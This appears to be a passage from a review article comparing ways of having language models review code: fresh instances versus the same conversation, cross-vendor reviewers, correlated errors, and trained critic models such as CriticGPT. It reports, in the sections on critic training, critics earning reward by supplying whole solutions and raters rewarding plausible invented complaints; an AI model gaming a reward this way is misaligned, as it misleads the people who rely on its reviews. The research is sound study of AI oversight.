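Khullar and colleagues found the largest effect when models judged mistakes they had just made, and often little or none when the code came from elsewhere. Song planted errors after the model had written the artifacts, so the same-conversation reviewer was judging mistakes it had not made. Tsui also found a strong effect with planted errors, but nobody had asked the models to check anything, and adding the single word "Wait" removed most of the effect. Song's reviewers had an explicit request with a list of things to check. If the two earlier results carry over to code review, planted errors and an explicit request should together leave only a small effect.

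Song's same-conversation condition may also differ from a real follow-up question. Every review ran in a separate process with its own context window, and Song does not explain how the reviewer received the history of the original conversation. If the history was pasted in as text, the artifact was in a user's message in all four conditions, whereas Khullar and colleagues and Tsui varied whether it was in a user's message or the model's own.

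The studies also measured different things. A model can rate its own patch 8 instead of 6 and still name the same fault when asked to list faults, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean the reviewer overlooks more. The weak result could also be due to noise. An experiment with 30 artifacts and large swings between runs could easily miss a moderate difference, so its p-value of 0.26 is not evidence that the two kinds of review are equally good.

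The findings on reasoning are harder to reconcile. Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models, while Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that a reasoning model has already corrected the mistakes it can notice by the time it finishes the patch, so it is left to rate only those its reasoning missed or accepted.

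Conversation length may matter in practice, though it can't explain the ratings in the short tests. Song estimates that a typical working session uses more than 50,000 tokens, while an artifact and a review prompt take up about 5,000. Song also cites research in which models did worse as their input grew. A new conversation removes this problem along with any leniency.

### Whether to show the reviewer the request

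Song's two fresh-instance conditions differ in whether the reviewer sees the original prompt. The reviewer without the prompt scored 28.6%, compared with 23.8% for the reviewer with it. Song suggests that any material from the original conversation may influence the reviewer's judgement. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057) and the reviewer with the prompt did better in the third run, at 26.9% compared with 23.7%.

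The prompt also had little chance to help in this experiment. A reviewer can notice from the code alone that a business-day counter includes Saturdays. If the reviewer used the prompt to find a missing feature that wasn't a planted error, the matching program would count the finding as a false alarm.

Avoiding the leniency doesn't require hiding the request from the reviewer, either. The new-context reviewers in the study by Khullar and colleagues saw the problem the patch was supposed to solve, but their conversation didn't present the patch as their own work. They separated correct patches from incorrect ones better than the reviewers in the original conversation did.

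A reviewer that hasn't seen the request may report a deliberate choice as a fault, as in the list-splitting example. It can also miss a real fault, such as a function that returns the oldest files first when the user asked for the newest first. Even with the task description, Jin and Chen's reviewers sometimes rejected correct code over a requirement that the description didn't include.

The most sensible compromise is probably to follow Anthropic's advice and give a fresh instance the draft and the requirements, but not the writer's reasoning. Copying the first message may not be enough, because users often add or change requirements later. Asking the writer to summarise the requirements is also risky, because a writer that misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the summary, and the reviewer will then check the code against it. Users can avoid this by compiling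 the requirements from their own messages.

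## Experiments on review by a different model

A fresh instance of the model that wrote the code doesn't have the original conversation, but it has the same training, so it may miss the same mistakes. A different model may catch them, but it is usually also stronger or weaker than the writer. If its review improves the code, the cause could be that it misses different mistakes or just that it is more skilled. To begin to separate these explanations, an experiment also has to let each model review its own drafts.

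### Claude and GPT-5.5 in every pairing

Xiang and colleagues tested review by a different model with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running each in its own company's coding tool at a high reasoning setting. Both models wrote a Python program for each of 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs only by reading them. The table shows how many of the 116 programs were correct before and after review.

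| Writer | Reviewer | Right before | Fixes | Regressions | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |

The researchers tested each effect using only the problems where review changed the outcome, since a review with no real effect should fix about as many drafts as it breaks. After a correction for the number of comparisons, GPT-5.5's drafts improved significantly with either reviewer (p = 0.001 with Claude, 0.022 with GPT-5.5). The loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts was barely significant (p = 0.046).

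When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 26 of the 33 wrong ones (79%) and broke 5 of the 83 right ones (6%). By the break-even rule, a reviewer with those rates fixes more drafts than it breaks as long as the writer is right less than about 93% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was right 72% of the time. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 of the 10 wrong ones (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 right ones (12%). The break-even point at those rates is 71%, but Claude was right 91% of the time, so the review broke more drafts than it fixed.

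The two writers' different starting points complicate the comparison. A reviewer could gain at most 10 programs on Claude's drafts and 33 on GPT-5.5's. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of who reviews whom, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own (64% and 7%), it would have fixed about 6 and broken about 8. So the higher starting point alone would turn the gain of 15 programs that GPT-5.5 made on its own drafts into a loss of one or two. The actual loss was 10, because GPT-5.5 fixed a smaller share of Claude's wrong drafts and broke a larger share of the right ones. The lower fix rate makes sense if the few mistakes a strong writer leaves are hard ones. The difference in the share broken, 12% against 7%, could easily be chance with counts this small.

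Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code rather than the reverse, but the difference was not significant when they compared the two orders directly. The orders had different outcomes on 18 problems. GPT-5.5 writing and Claude reviewing succeeded on 13 of these, and the reverse succeeded on the other five (p = 0.14 after correction). For someone who already has a draft from GPT-5.5, the relevant comparison is between review by Claude and review by a fresh instance of GPT-5.5, where Claude leads by six programs (104 to 98). By the same test, a difference of six would fall below p = 0.05, even before correction, only if there were no problems where review by GPT-5.5 succeeded and review by Claude failed.

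### The reviewer that always writes a program

The final scores depended much more on the reviewer than on the writer. When Claude reviewed, 104 or 106 programs were correct at the end, depending on the writer, compared with 96 or 98 when GPT-5.5 reviewed.

This may be because the review prompt required a complete program in every case. The reviewer never had to decide separately whether the draft needed changing, and could write its own solution instead. Claude got 106 programs right when it worked alone and 104 when it started from GPT-5.5's drafts, so there is no evidence here that the drafts helped it.

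Xiang and colleagues also read some of the changed programs. In one regression, Claude's passing program found the median of a moving window by keeping the numbers in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new version failed. In another, GPT-5.5 deleted a check for an edge case from its own draft. The good repairs tended to be narrower, such as restoring deleted values in a data structure while leaving the rest of the program alone. The researchers did not measure how often each model rewrote a draft, so this pattern is an impression from selected cases. They suggest prompting the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, and to keep the writer's structure when in doubt.

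In one of the 26 fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that GPT-5.5 had put around its program. The marks had kept the evaluator from reading the program, but there was no bug to find. Xiang and colleagues did not classify all the fixes, so it isn't clear how many were of this kind. Such fixes make GPT-5.5 look like a worse programmer than it was, and the review look more perceptive.

### The cost of one more correct program

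A review adds a second model call. Xiang and colleagues calculated the cost from token counts and the companies' listed prices, and measured the time for each problem.

| Setup | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Right out of 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | $0.19 | 38.5 s | 83 |
| GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.5 | $0.31 | 67.9 s | 98 |
| GPT-5.5, then Claude | $0.44 | 112.4 s | 104 |
| Claude alone | $0.23 | 86.2 s | 106 |
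| Claude, then GPT-5.5 | $0.38 | 118.0 s | 96 |
| Claude, then Claude | $0.39 | 135.8 s | 106 |

When GPT-5.5 wrote the drafts, each correct program gained through review cost about $0.95 with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and about $1.40 with Claude. Claude's review yielded six more correct programs than GPT-5.5's, at about $2.50 for each of the six. A user who can choose Claude as the reviewer can usually choose it as the writer too, and no reviewed setup beat Claude working alone. Having Claude write the programs cost under 4 cents more per problem than having GPT-5.5 write them and produced 23 more correct programs, at about $0.18 for each additional one.

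The difference in writing time may explain why a second pass helped GPT-5.5 and not Claude. Claude took more than twice as long to write a draft, and Xiang and colleagues think it did more checking along the way. GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed its drafts in less time than Claude took to write its own. Some of the benefit of GPT-5.5's review may therefore come from work it could have done the first time. A higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.5, which the experiment didn't use, might have produced part of the gain in a single call.

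### Collecting faults from two models

The results change somewhat if the reviewers only list faults and leave the code alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors from the fresh-instance experiment, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including Claude's earlier reviews, there were 900 sessions, of which Song excluded 14 failed calls and the 30 sessions of doubtful origin. The table gives the average F1 score in percent for reviewers in a new conversation.

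| Reviewer | Artifact only | Artifact and request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the writer) | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |

None of the outside reviewers differed significantly from the fresh instance of Claude that saw only the artifact. Every reviewer except GPT-5.4 scored lower when it also saw the request. The drop was not significant for Claude, and Song did not test its significance for the outside models. For Gemini Flash, most of the drop disappears if failed calls count as reviews without findings.

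Song then measured how many errors two reviews find together. One fresh-instance review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and one review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-instance reviews by Claude found significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%, p = 0.006). Adding Gemini Pro as a third reviewer alongside Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the total only to 58.0%.

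Much of that advantage seems to come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer on these artifacts. On the 29 artifacts where no call failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%), while the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%). Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 14 points. Mixing the models may account for the other 4, but that difference is not significant (p = 0.18).

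The results also depend on which runs are compared. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figures use the best run. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Combining two lists of findings also combines their false alarms. About seven in ten reports from either reviewer matched no planted error, though some of those may have been real faults. Severity labels did little to separate correct findings from false alarms, since the outside models rated 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms as major or critical.

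Different models found somewhat different errors. Song measured this by the Jaccard index, the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. Averaged over pairs of runs, the index was 52% for two fresh-instance reviews by Claude, 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini Flash. It was 60% for Claude in a new conversation and Claude in the original one. A new conversation hardly changed which errors Claude found, and using a different model changed the errors found a little. Part of the drop between models may only reflect that some find more errors than others, which by itself lowers the index.

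For code alone, the outside reviewers had no advantage. On the ten Python programs, the fresh instance of Claude scored 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its reports was correct (36% against 47%). The outside reviewers did better on the ten technical tutorials, where all six setups with an outside reviewer scored between 30.1% and 42.1% and all four with Claude scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand it better, and that another model brings different expectations to a document. With ten artifacts per category and no significance tests, either pattern could be due to chance, but the overall average is still not a reliable guide for someone who wants to check code.

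Outside reviewers also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge, a mistake the writer is less likely to make. These gaps caused about 9% of their false alarms, according to a keyword search whose results nobody checked by hand. Most often, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, which a user can look up.

Song lists several further limitations. The experiment used only one model at each level of ability, and GPT-5.4 belongs to a later generation than the Gemini models, so the effect of a reviewer's ability can't be separated from the effect of using a different model. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and there is no record of which directory that was. The matching program can credit a finding just because it cites the right line. It may also have undercounted Claude's findings, many of which were in English, which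 would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, the mixed pair did no better than two reviews by the same model.

### Failed reviews that look clean

Song's 14 failed calls were originally counted as reviews that found nothing. The same mistake can happen in practice, since a review by another company's model usually runs through a separate program and can fail without the user noticing.

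Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested a tool that passes finished answers from one company's model to another company's model for review. They simulated reviewers that received 1%, 50% or 99% of the material, or all but one character, and then returned a clean verdict. An earlier version of the tool had accepted all four as complete reviews. It had also accepted a verdict from a reviewer program that ended with an error. They discovered this second fault after they had begun collecting data for a new study, and had to set aside 25 observations because the tool had not recorded which reviews were affected.

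Xu and Chen also ran a small pilot with 20 answers to questions about an existing codebase. A Claude model judged that the review contained something worth acting on in 8 cases, 2 of the 10 where Claude reviewed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 6 of the 10 where Codex reviewed Claude. Xiang and colleagues' results might lead one to expect the opposite, but Xu and Chen warn against using the pilot to rank the models, because the tasks and answers differed between the two groups and the judge came from the same family as one of the models in each pair.

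### A reasoning model that reviews a code specialist

In *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026), the reviewer model critiques the draft and the writer model makes the changes. If the reviewer finds no bug, the draft stays as it is. The writer is Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small model that specialises in code. The reviewer is Qwen3-32B, a larger general model from the same family that can reason before it answers.

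Miller tested this on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the two Python benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Setup | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Code specialist alone | 78.0 | 67.5 |
| General model alone, without reasoning | 84.1 | not given |
| General model plans, specialist writes | 75.6 | not given |
| Specialist writes, general model reviews, specialist fixes | 87.8 | 69.8 |

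On HumanEval+, the pair solved 144 of 164 problems, six more than the general model alone. Letting the specialist retry when its program failed the examples in the task raised the score to 90.2%. This is the only one of these code experiments in which a writer and reviewer together beat both models working alone, so it could be evidence that they complement each other. But the comparison isn't fair, because Miller turned the general model's reasoning off when it worked alone and on when it reviewed. With reasoning on, it might have solved those six problems by itself. Miller also didn't have the specialist review its own drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required a second model.

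Planning did worse than review with the same two models. In 7 of the 15 cases where the plan led the specialist to fail on a program it could otherwise write, the specialist used a library function suggested in the plan without importing it. Miller thinks review works better because a bug report concerns specific lines, while a plan is abstract.

Review helped much less on MBPP+, where the task description is often a single sentence and one example. Miller concludes that a reviewer needs a detailed description to judge against. This fits Jin and Chen's finding that models rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. Having the general model expand the description first did not help on MBPP+, presumably because it could only guess what the task's writer intended. Skipping the review when the description was short did not help either. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too,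 but a missing requirement may well limit every reviewer, whichever company made it.

### Why two models may share a blind spot

Models from different companies learn from much the same public text and code, and can pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options, random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. When both were wrong, one model from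 Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but a reviewer that chooses the same wrong option as the writer still misses the mistake. Suppose a reviewer works out its own answer and approves a draft that matches it. If it also gets half of the questions the writer missed wrong, and gives the writer's answer on 60% of those, it approves 30% of the writer's mistakes. If it agreed only by chance, it would approve 17%. When Kim and colleagues scored models against a judge's own answers, every judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. Something similar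 may have happened when GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct programs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more recent evidence for the same conclusion. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether programs fail the same tests, since programs have no fixed list of wrong answers to compare. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average. For programs by 12 models on 224 contest problems, about two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. The overlap was greater on edge cases,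 where a user most wants a reviewer to catch failures.

When several programs voted on each result, groups from different models still did better, achieving 44% of the improvement possible if their failures had been unrelated, compared with about 25% for groups from one model. Stronger models also had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The studies measured different things, and many of the code models were small or old, so it's hard to say which pattern applies to the best current models.

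Programs written by coding agents can share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people, working independently from the same specification, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed a first screening, and the researchers ran each one on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were unrelated.

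Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in determining whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains them all. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from four of the five agent systems. Even a reviewer model from another company would probably approve the code if it made the same mistake.

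But 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, so another model would often not have made the same mistake. When groups of three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. These experiments also measure shared mistakes in writing programs, and a model may recognise a mistake in review that it would have made itself. Song's data are more relevant because they come from review. Claude found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had found them independently, together they would have found about 96. They found 85, which suggests that they tended to miss the same ones, perhaps because some errors are hard for any model to see.

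### Difference or strength

The best evidence that a difference between writer and judge itself matters comes from tasks other than code. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers to maths, logic, puzzle and knowledge questions, using 37 models in all. They measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much it helps to keep only the answers a judge approves. The gap was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. It was also smaller when the writer and the judge gave more similar answers.

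Part of this may again be due to differences in starting accuracy, because a strong model's own answers contain few mistakes to filter out, while the answers from other families include those of much weaker models. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers is better evidence, since it doesn't depend directly on how many wrong answers there were. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. One would expect this if models tend to approve reasoning like their own, but a strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to notice.

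The code experiments suggest that the reviewer's strength matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, final scores followed the reviewer's strength, and GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse despite being a different model. Olausson and colleagues likewise found that weaker models repaired more programs with a stronger model's explanations. In Song's experiment, the weakest outside reviewer scored no better than the writer, and the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. None of these experiments compared a fresh instance with a different model that was equally good at the task, so none isolated the value of using a different model.

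For a user with two models, which one is better at the kind of code in question therefore matters more than whether they come from different companies. If one is clearly better, it should probably write the draft. If they are about equal, it is worth asking the model that didn't write the draft to list its faults, because it may find some that the first model would miss, and a list can't break a correct program unless someone acts on a false alarm.

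## Training models to criticise code

The reviewers in the experiments so far were mostly general-purpose models given a prompt, and a prompt may not bring out everything a model can detect. For example, models corrected many more errors when Tsui added the word "Wait", and Saunders and colleagues suspected that their models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques. Prompts do even less to reduce false alarms, because an instruction to be careful gives a model no information about which of its complaints are wrong.

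Training can supply that information. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No program can directly measure how good a critique is, so researchers reward something they can measure, such as people's ratings, test results after a revision, or how often the verdict is correct. Any of these can improve without the critiques getting better.

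### Critiques that people rate highly

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to criticise ChatGPT's code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model is now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

People can't easily rate a critique of code if they don't know what is wrong with the code. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also gave the contractors a critic model and told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

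The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and OpenAI used its predictions as the reward when training CriticGPT.

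### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

Critiques with more comments catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search. Each comment in a critique begins with a quotation from the code, and the procedure uses this format to make the model keep commenting:

1. The procedure writes the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. The model writes four versions of the critique.
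2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure removes the end mark from both, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing. It opens a new quotation in each, and the model writes four continuations of both.
4. The procedure repeats the scoring and the continuation until it has done four rounds. The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28.
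5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of *reward score + λ × number of quoted passages*.

The number λ sets how much each comment adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. If λ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one scores higher. McAleese and colleagues used four values of λ, which gave CriticGPT an average of two to five comments per critique. Their default setting averaged four comments, but they did not know which balance would help raters most.

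This control doesn't require retraining the model, and it compensated for a side effect of the training. Without the search, CriticGPT's comments were more often right than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less complete.

### What CriticGPT caught

The researchers compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT and with contractors who wrote critiques by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code. Both models still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. Since both models started from the same checkpoint, this suggests that prompting alone had left much of the model's ability unused.

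The contractors scored low partly because they wrote fewer comments and some of them didn't know the Python libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely do better than the models.

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on code where an earlier rater had noticed a natural bug. There, raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%.

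In another condition, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT and could edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those by unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone. These critiques were more complete than those by unaided contractors, and contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's.

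In one published sample, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the full path started with those characters, so it would also have accepted a file in a directory called `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT found this security hole. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of the other issues it raised.

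CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person read the critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and the critique may have influenced the person checking.

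### Hard code and confident mistakes

Critiques had no statistically significant benefit for contractors judging solutions to hard programming competition problems. The contractors saw two programs for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct program and couldn't run the code.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that a difference in computation caused this result. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a passing program for such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each program. The test also used an early critic without the search, so critiques might still help with hard code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model can easily find faults in code it can rarely write correctly.

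Saunders and colleagues had measured a difference between verdicts and critiques on summaries. McAleese and colleagues examined this difference on code, using discriminators, which are models trained only to predict whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

This figure should have been much lower if a critique could only report what a verdict had already detected. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't extract all of a model's knowledge. The result gives users a reason to ask for specific faults even after a model's verdict that the code looks fine. It doesn't show that critiques are better overall, because these cases were selected as the discriminator's worst.

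### Inserted bugs and natural ones

Inserted bugs were on average more severe than the natural bugs in the comparison and harder for people to find, so they are not a random sample of the mistakes that models make. However, people had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, which means that set leaves out the mistakes people overlook. The natural bugs that matter most in review could therefore be harder to find than those in either set.

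CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs and, without the search, learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. Its advantage over ChatGPT was also larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones.

Critics trained on code without inserted bugs did much worse at catching both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated evaluations by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues think this is because raters disagreed more when there was no known bug to look for, which made the reward model less reliable. Inserted bugs are therefore useful in training, but a critic's detection rate on them is weak evidence of how many natural bugs it would catch. The code in these tests was also short and never spanned several files.

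The disagreement among raters points to the main weakness of this reward, which is that a rater who can't verify an obscure complaint may reward it because it sounds expert. Training would then produce more such complaints. When the code has a known bug, the rater can at least check whether the critique mentions it, but this doesn't help with the critique's other comments. McAleese and colleagues say that the rate of invented bugs remained quite high.

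### Critiques that lead to a working program

Running tests on the revised code removes the need for raters. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model, to criticise code written by an unchanged copy of itself. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on each draft, and the unchanged copy then revises the draft. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic never sees test results when it reviews new code.

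Before this, the critic learned from example critiques. The researchers had the model write these using hints based on test results, then trained it to write the same critiques without the hints. The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
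| Same model, untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| Trained on examples only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Trained on examples and reward | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| The same, five rounds | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 |

Training on example critiques made the critic fix more drafts but also break more. Training with the reward then cut these regressions by more than two thirds. One review by the trained critic reached 11.76%, the same as a review by an untrained critic with access to the test results.

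The trained critic led the writer to fix about 5% of wrong drafts and break about 11% of right ones. By the break-even rule, review at those rates would lower the pass rate if the writer was right more than about a third of the time. But on the easier MBPP+ problems, the critic led the writer to fix about 11% of wrong drafts and break about 2% of right ones, raising the pass rate from 77.83% to 78.84%.

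On CodeContests, the critic also helped a stronger writer, GPT-4o. One round of critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03%, and five rounds raised it to 25.45%. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.32% to 33.39%, but GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 34.82% and the untrained Qwen model's raised it to 35.36%. Training a critic for one writer and one set of problems therefore didn't reliably make it a better reviewer for another writer.

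### Critics that hand over the solution

A critic can earn the reward for a working revision without identifying the fault, by describing a new solution for the writer to implement. Some results from the study by Xie and colleagues suggest that the trained critic did this to some extent. Revisions based on its critiques were less similar to the drafts than those based on self-critique, with average similarity scores of 0.313 and 0.482. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the first drafts. The example critiques may partly explain this, because the hints told the model to recommend a fresh start when a draft failed completely.

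Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of copying directly in *Steer, Don't Solve*. Their critics comment every 5 or 10 steps while a coding agent works on an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues. In a sample of 50 issues, the agent solved 32 when the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, could give detailed advice. In 23 of the 50, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from the critic. When Claude could give only general guidance, the agent solved 22 issues and copied that much in one.

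Detailed advice produced more working code, but much of the improvement came from Claude supplying the patch in its critique. The general critiques are a fairer test of how well a critique identifies what was wrong with the draft.

Gandhi and colleagues trained small critic models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to give general guidance. Both first learned from Claude's critiques. For the 4-billion-parameter version, a judge model then picked the best and worst of ten critiques at each point, and further training made critiques like the best ones more likely. Six larger agents each solved a larger share of issues when paired with the trained critic that helped them most, with gains of 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

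Besides finding faults, the critics achieved some of these gains by reminding agents to submit their work before they ran out of steps. The agent with the largest gain, GLM-4.7-Flash, submitted a patch in 36.0% of runs without a critic and 83.4% with one. But OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B already submitted in 95.2% of runs without a critic, and a trained critic still raised its share of solved issues from 20.4% to 34.8%. The untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered that share to 16.8%, so the training made a difference.

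Forbidding concrete code removes the easiest way to hand over a solution, but the second stage of training then depends on a judge model to rate whether the advice is correct and clear. These ratings have the same weakness as human ratings, since persuasive advice can score well even when it is wrong.

### Explanations of wrong code

In *LEDEX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained three open models to explain why a program failed and then repair it. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo wrong programs, each with its error message or failed test, asked for an explanation and a repair, and ran the repairs. They kept the 13,735 explanations whose repairs passed every test and used them as training examples.

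Reinforcement learning followed, with separate rewards for the repair and the explanation. The repair's reward was higher if it passed more tests and resembled known correct repairs. The explanation's reward was higher if its meaning was close to that of explanations that had led to correct repairs, as measured by a text-comparison model. The explanation's reward was (50S − 35)/3, where S is the average similarity, so a similarity of 0.7 gave 0 and a perfect match gave 5.

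The table shows the percentage of failing programs that each model repaired when it explained the fault first.

| Model | Prompted only | Trained on examples | Examples and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15B | 6.41 | 16.56 | 17.59 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.10 | 17.60 | 20.84 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 11.97 | 20.06 | 23.50 |

The explanation contributed little to these repairs. After the full training, the same models repaired 17.50%, 19.95% and 22.58% when they skipped the explanation. The models' first drafts also improved, so only part of the rise in overall pass rates came from better debugging. On MBPP, StarCoder's pass rate after explanation and repair was about 18 points higher than with prompting alone, but about 11 of those points came from better first drafts.

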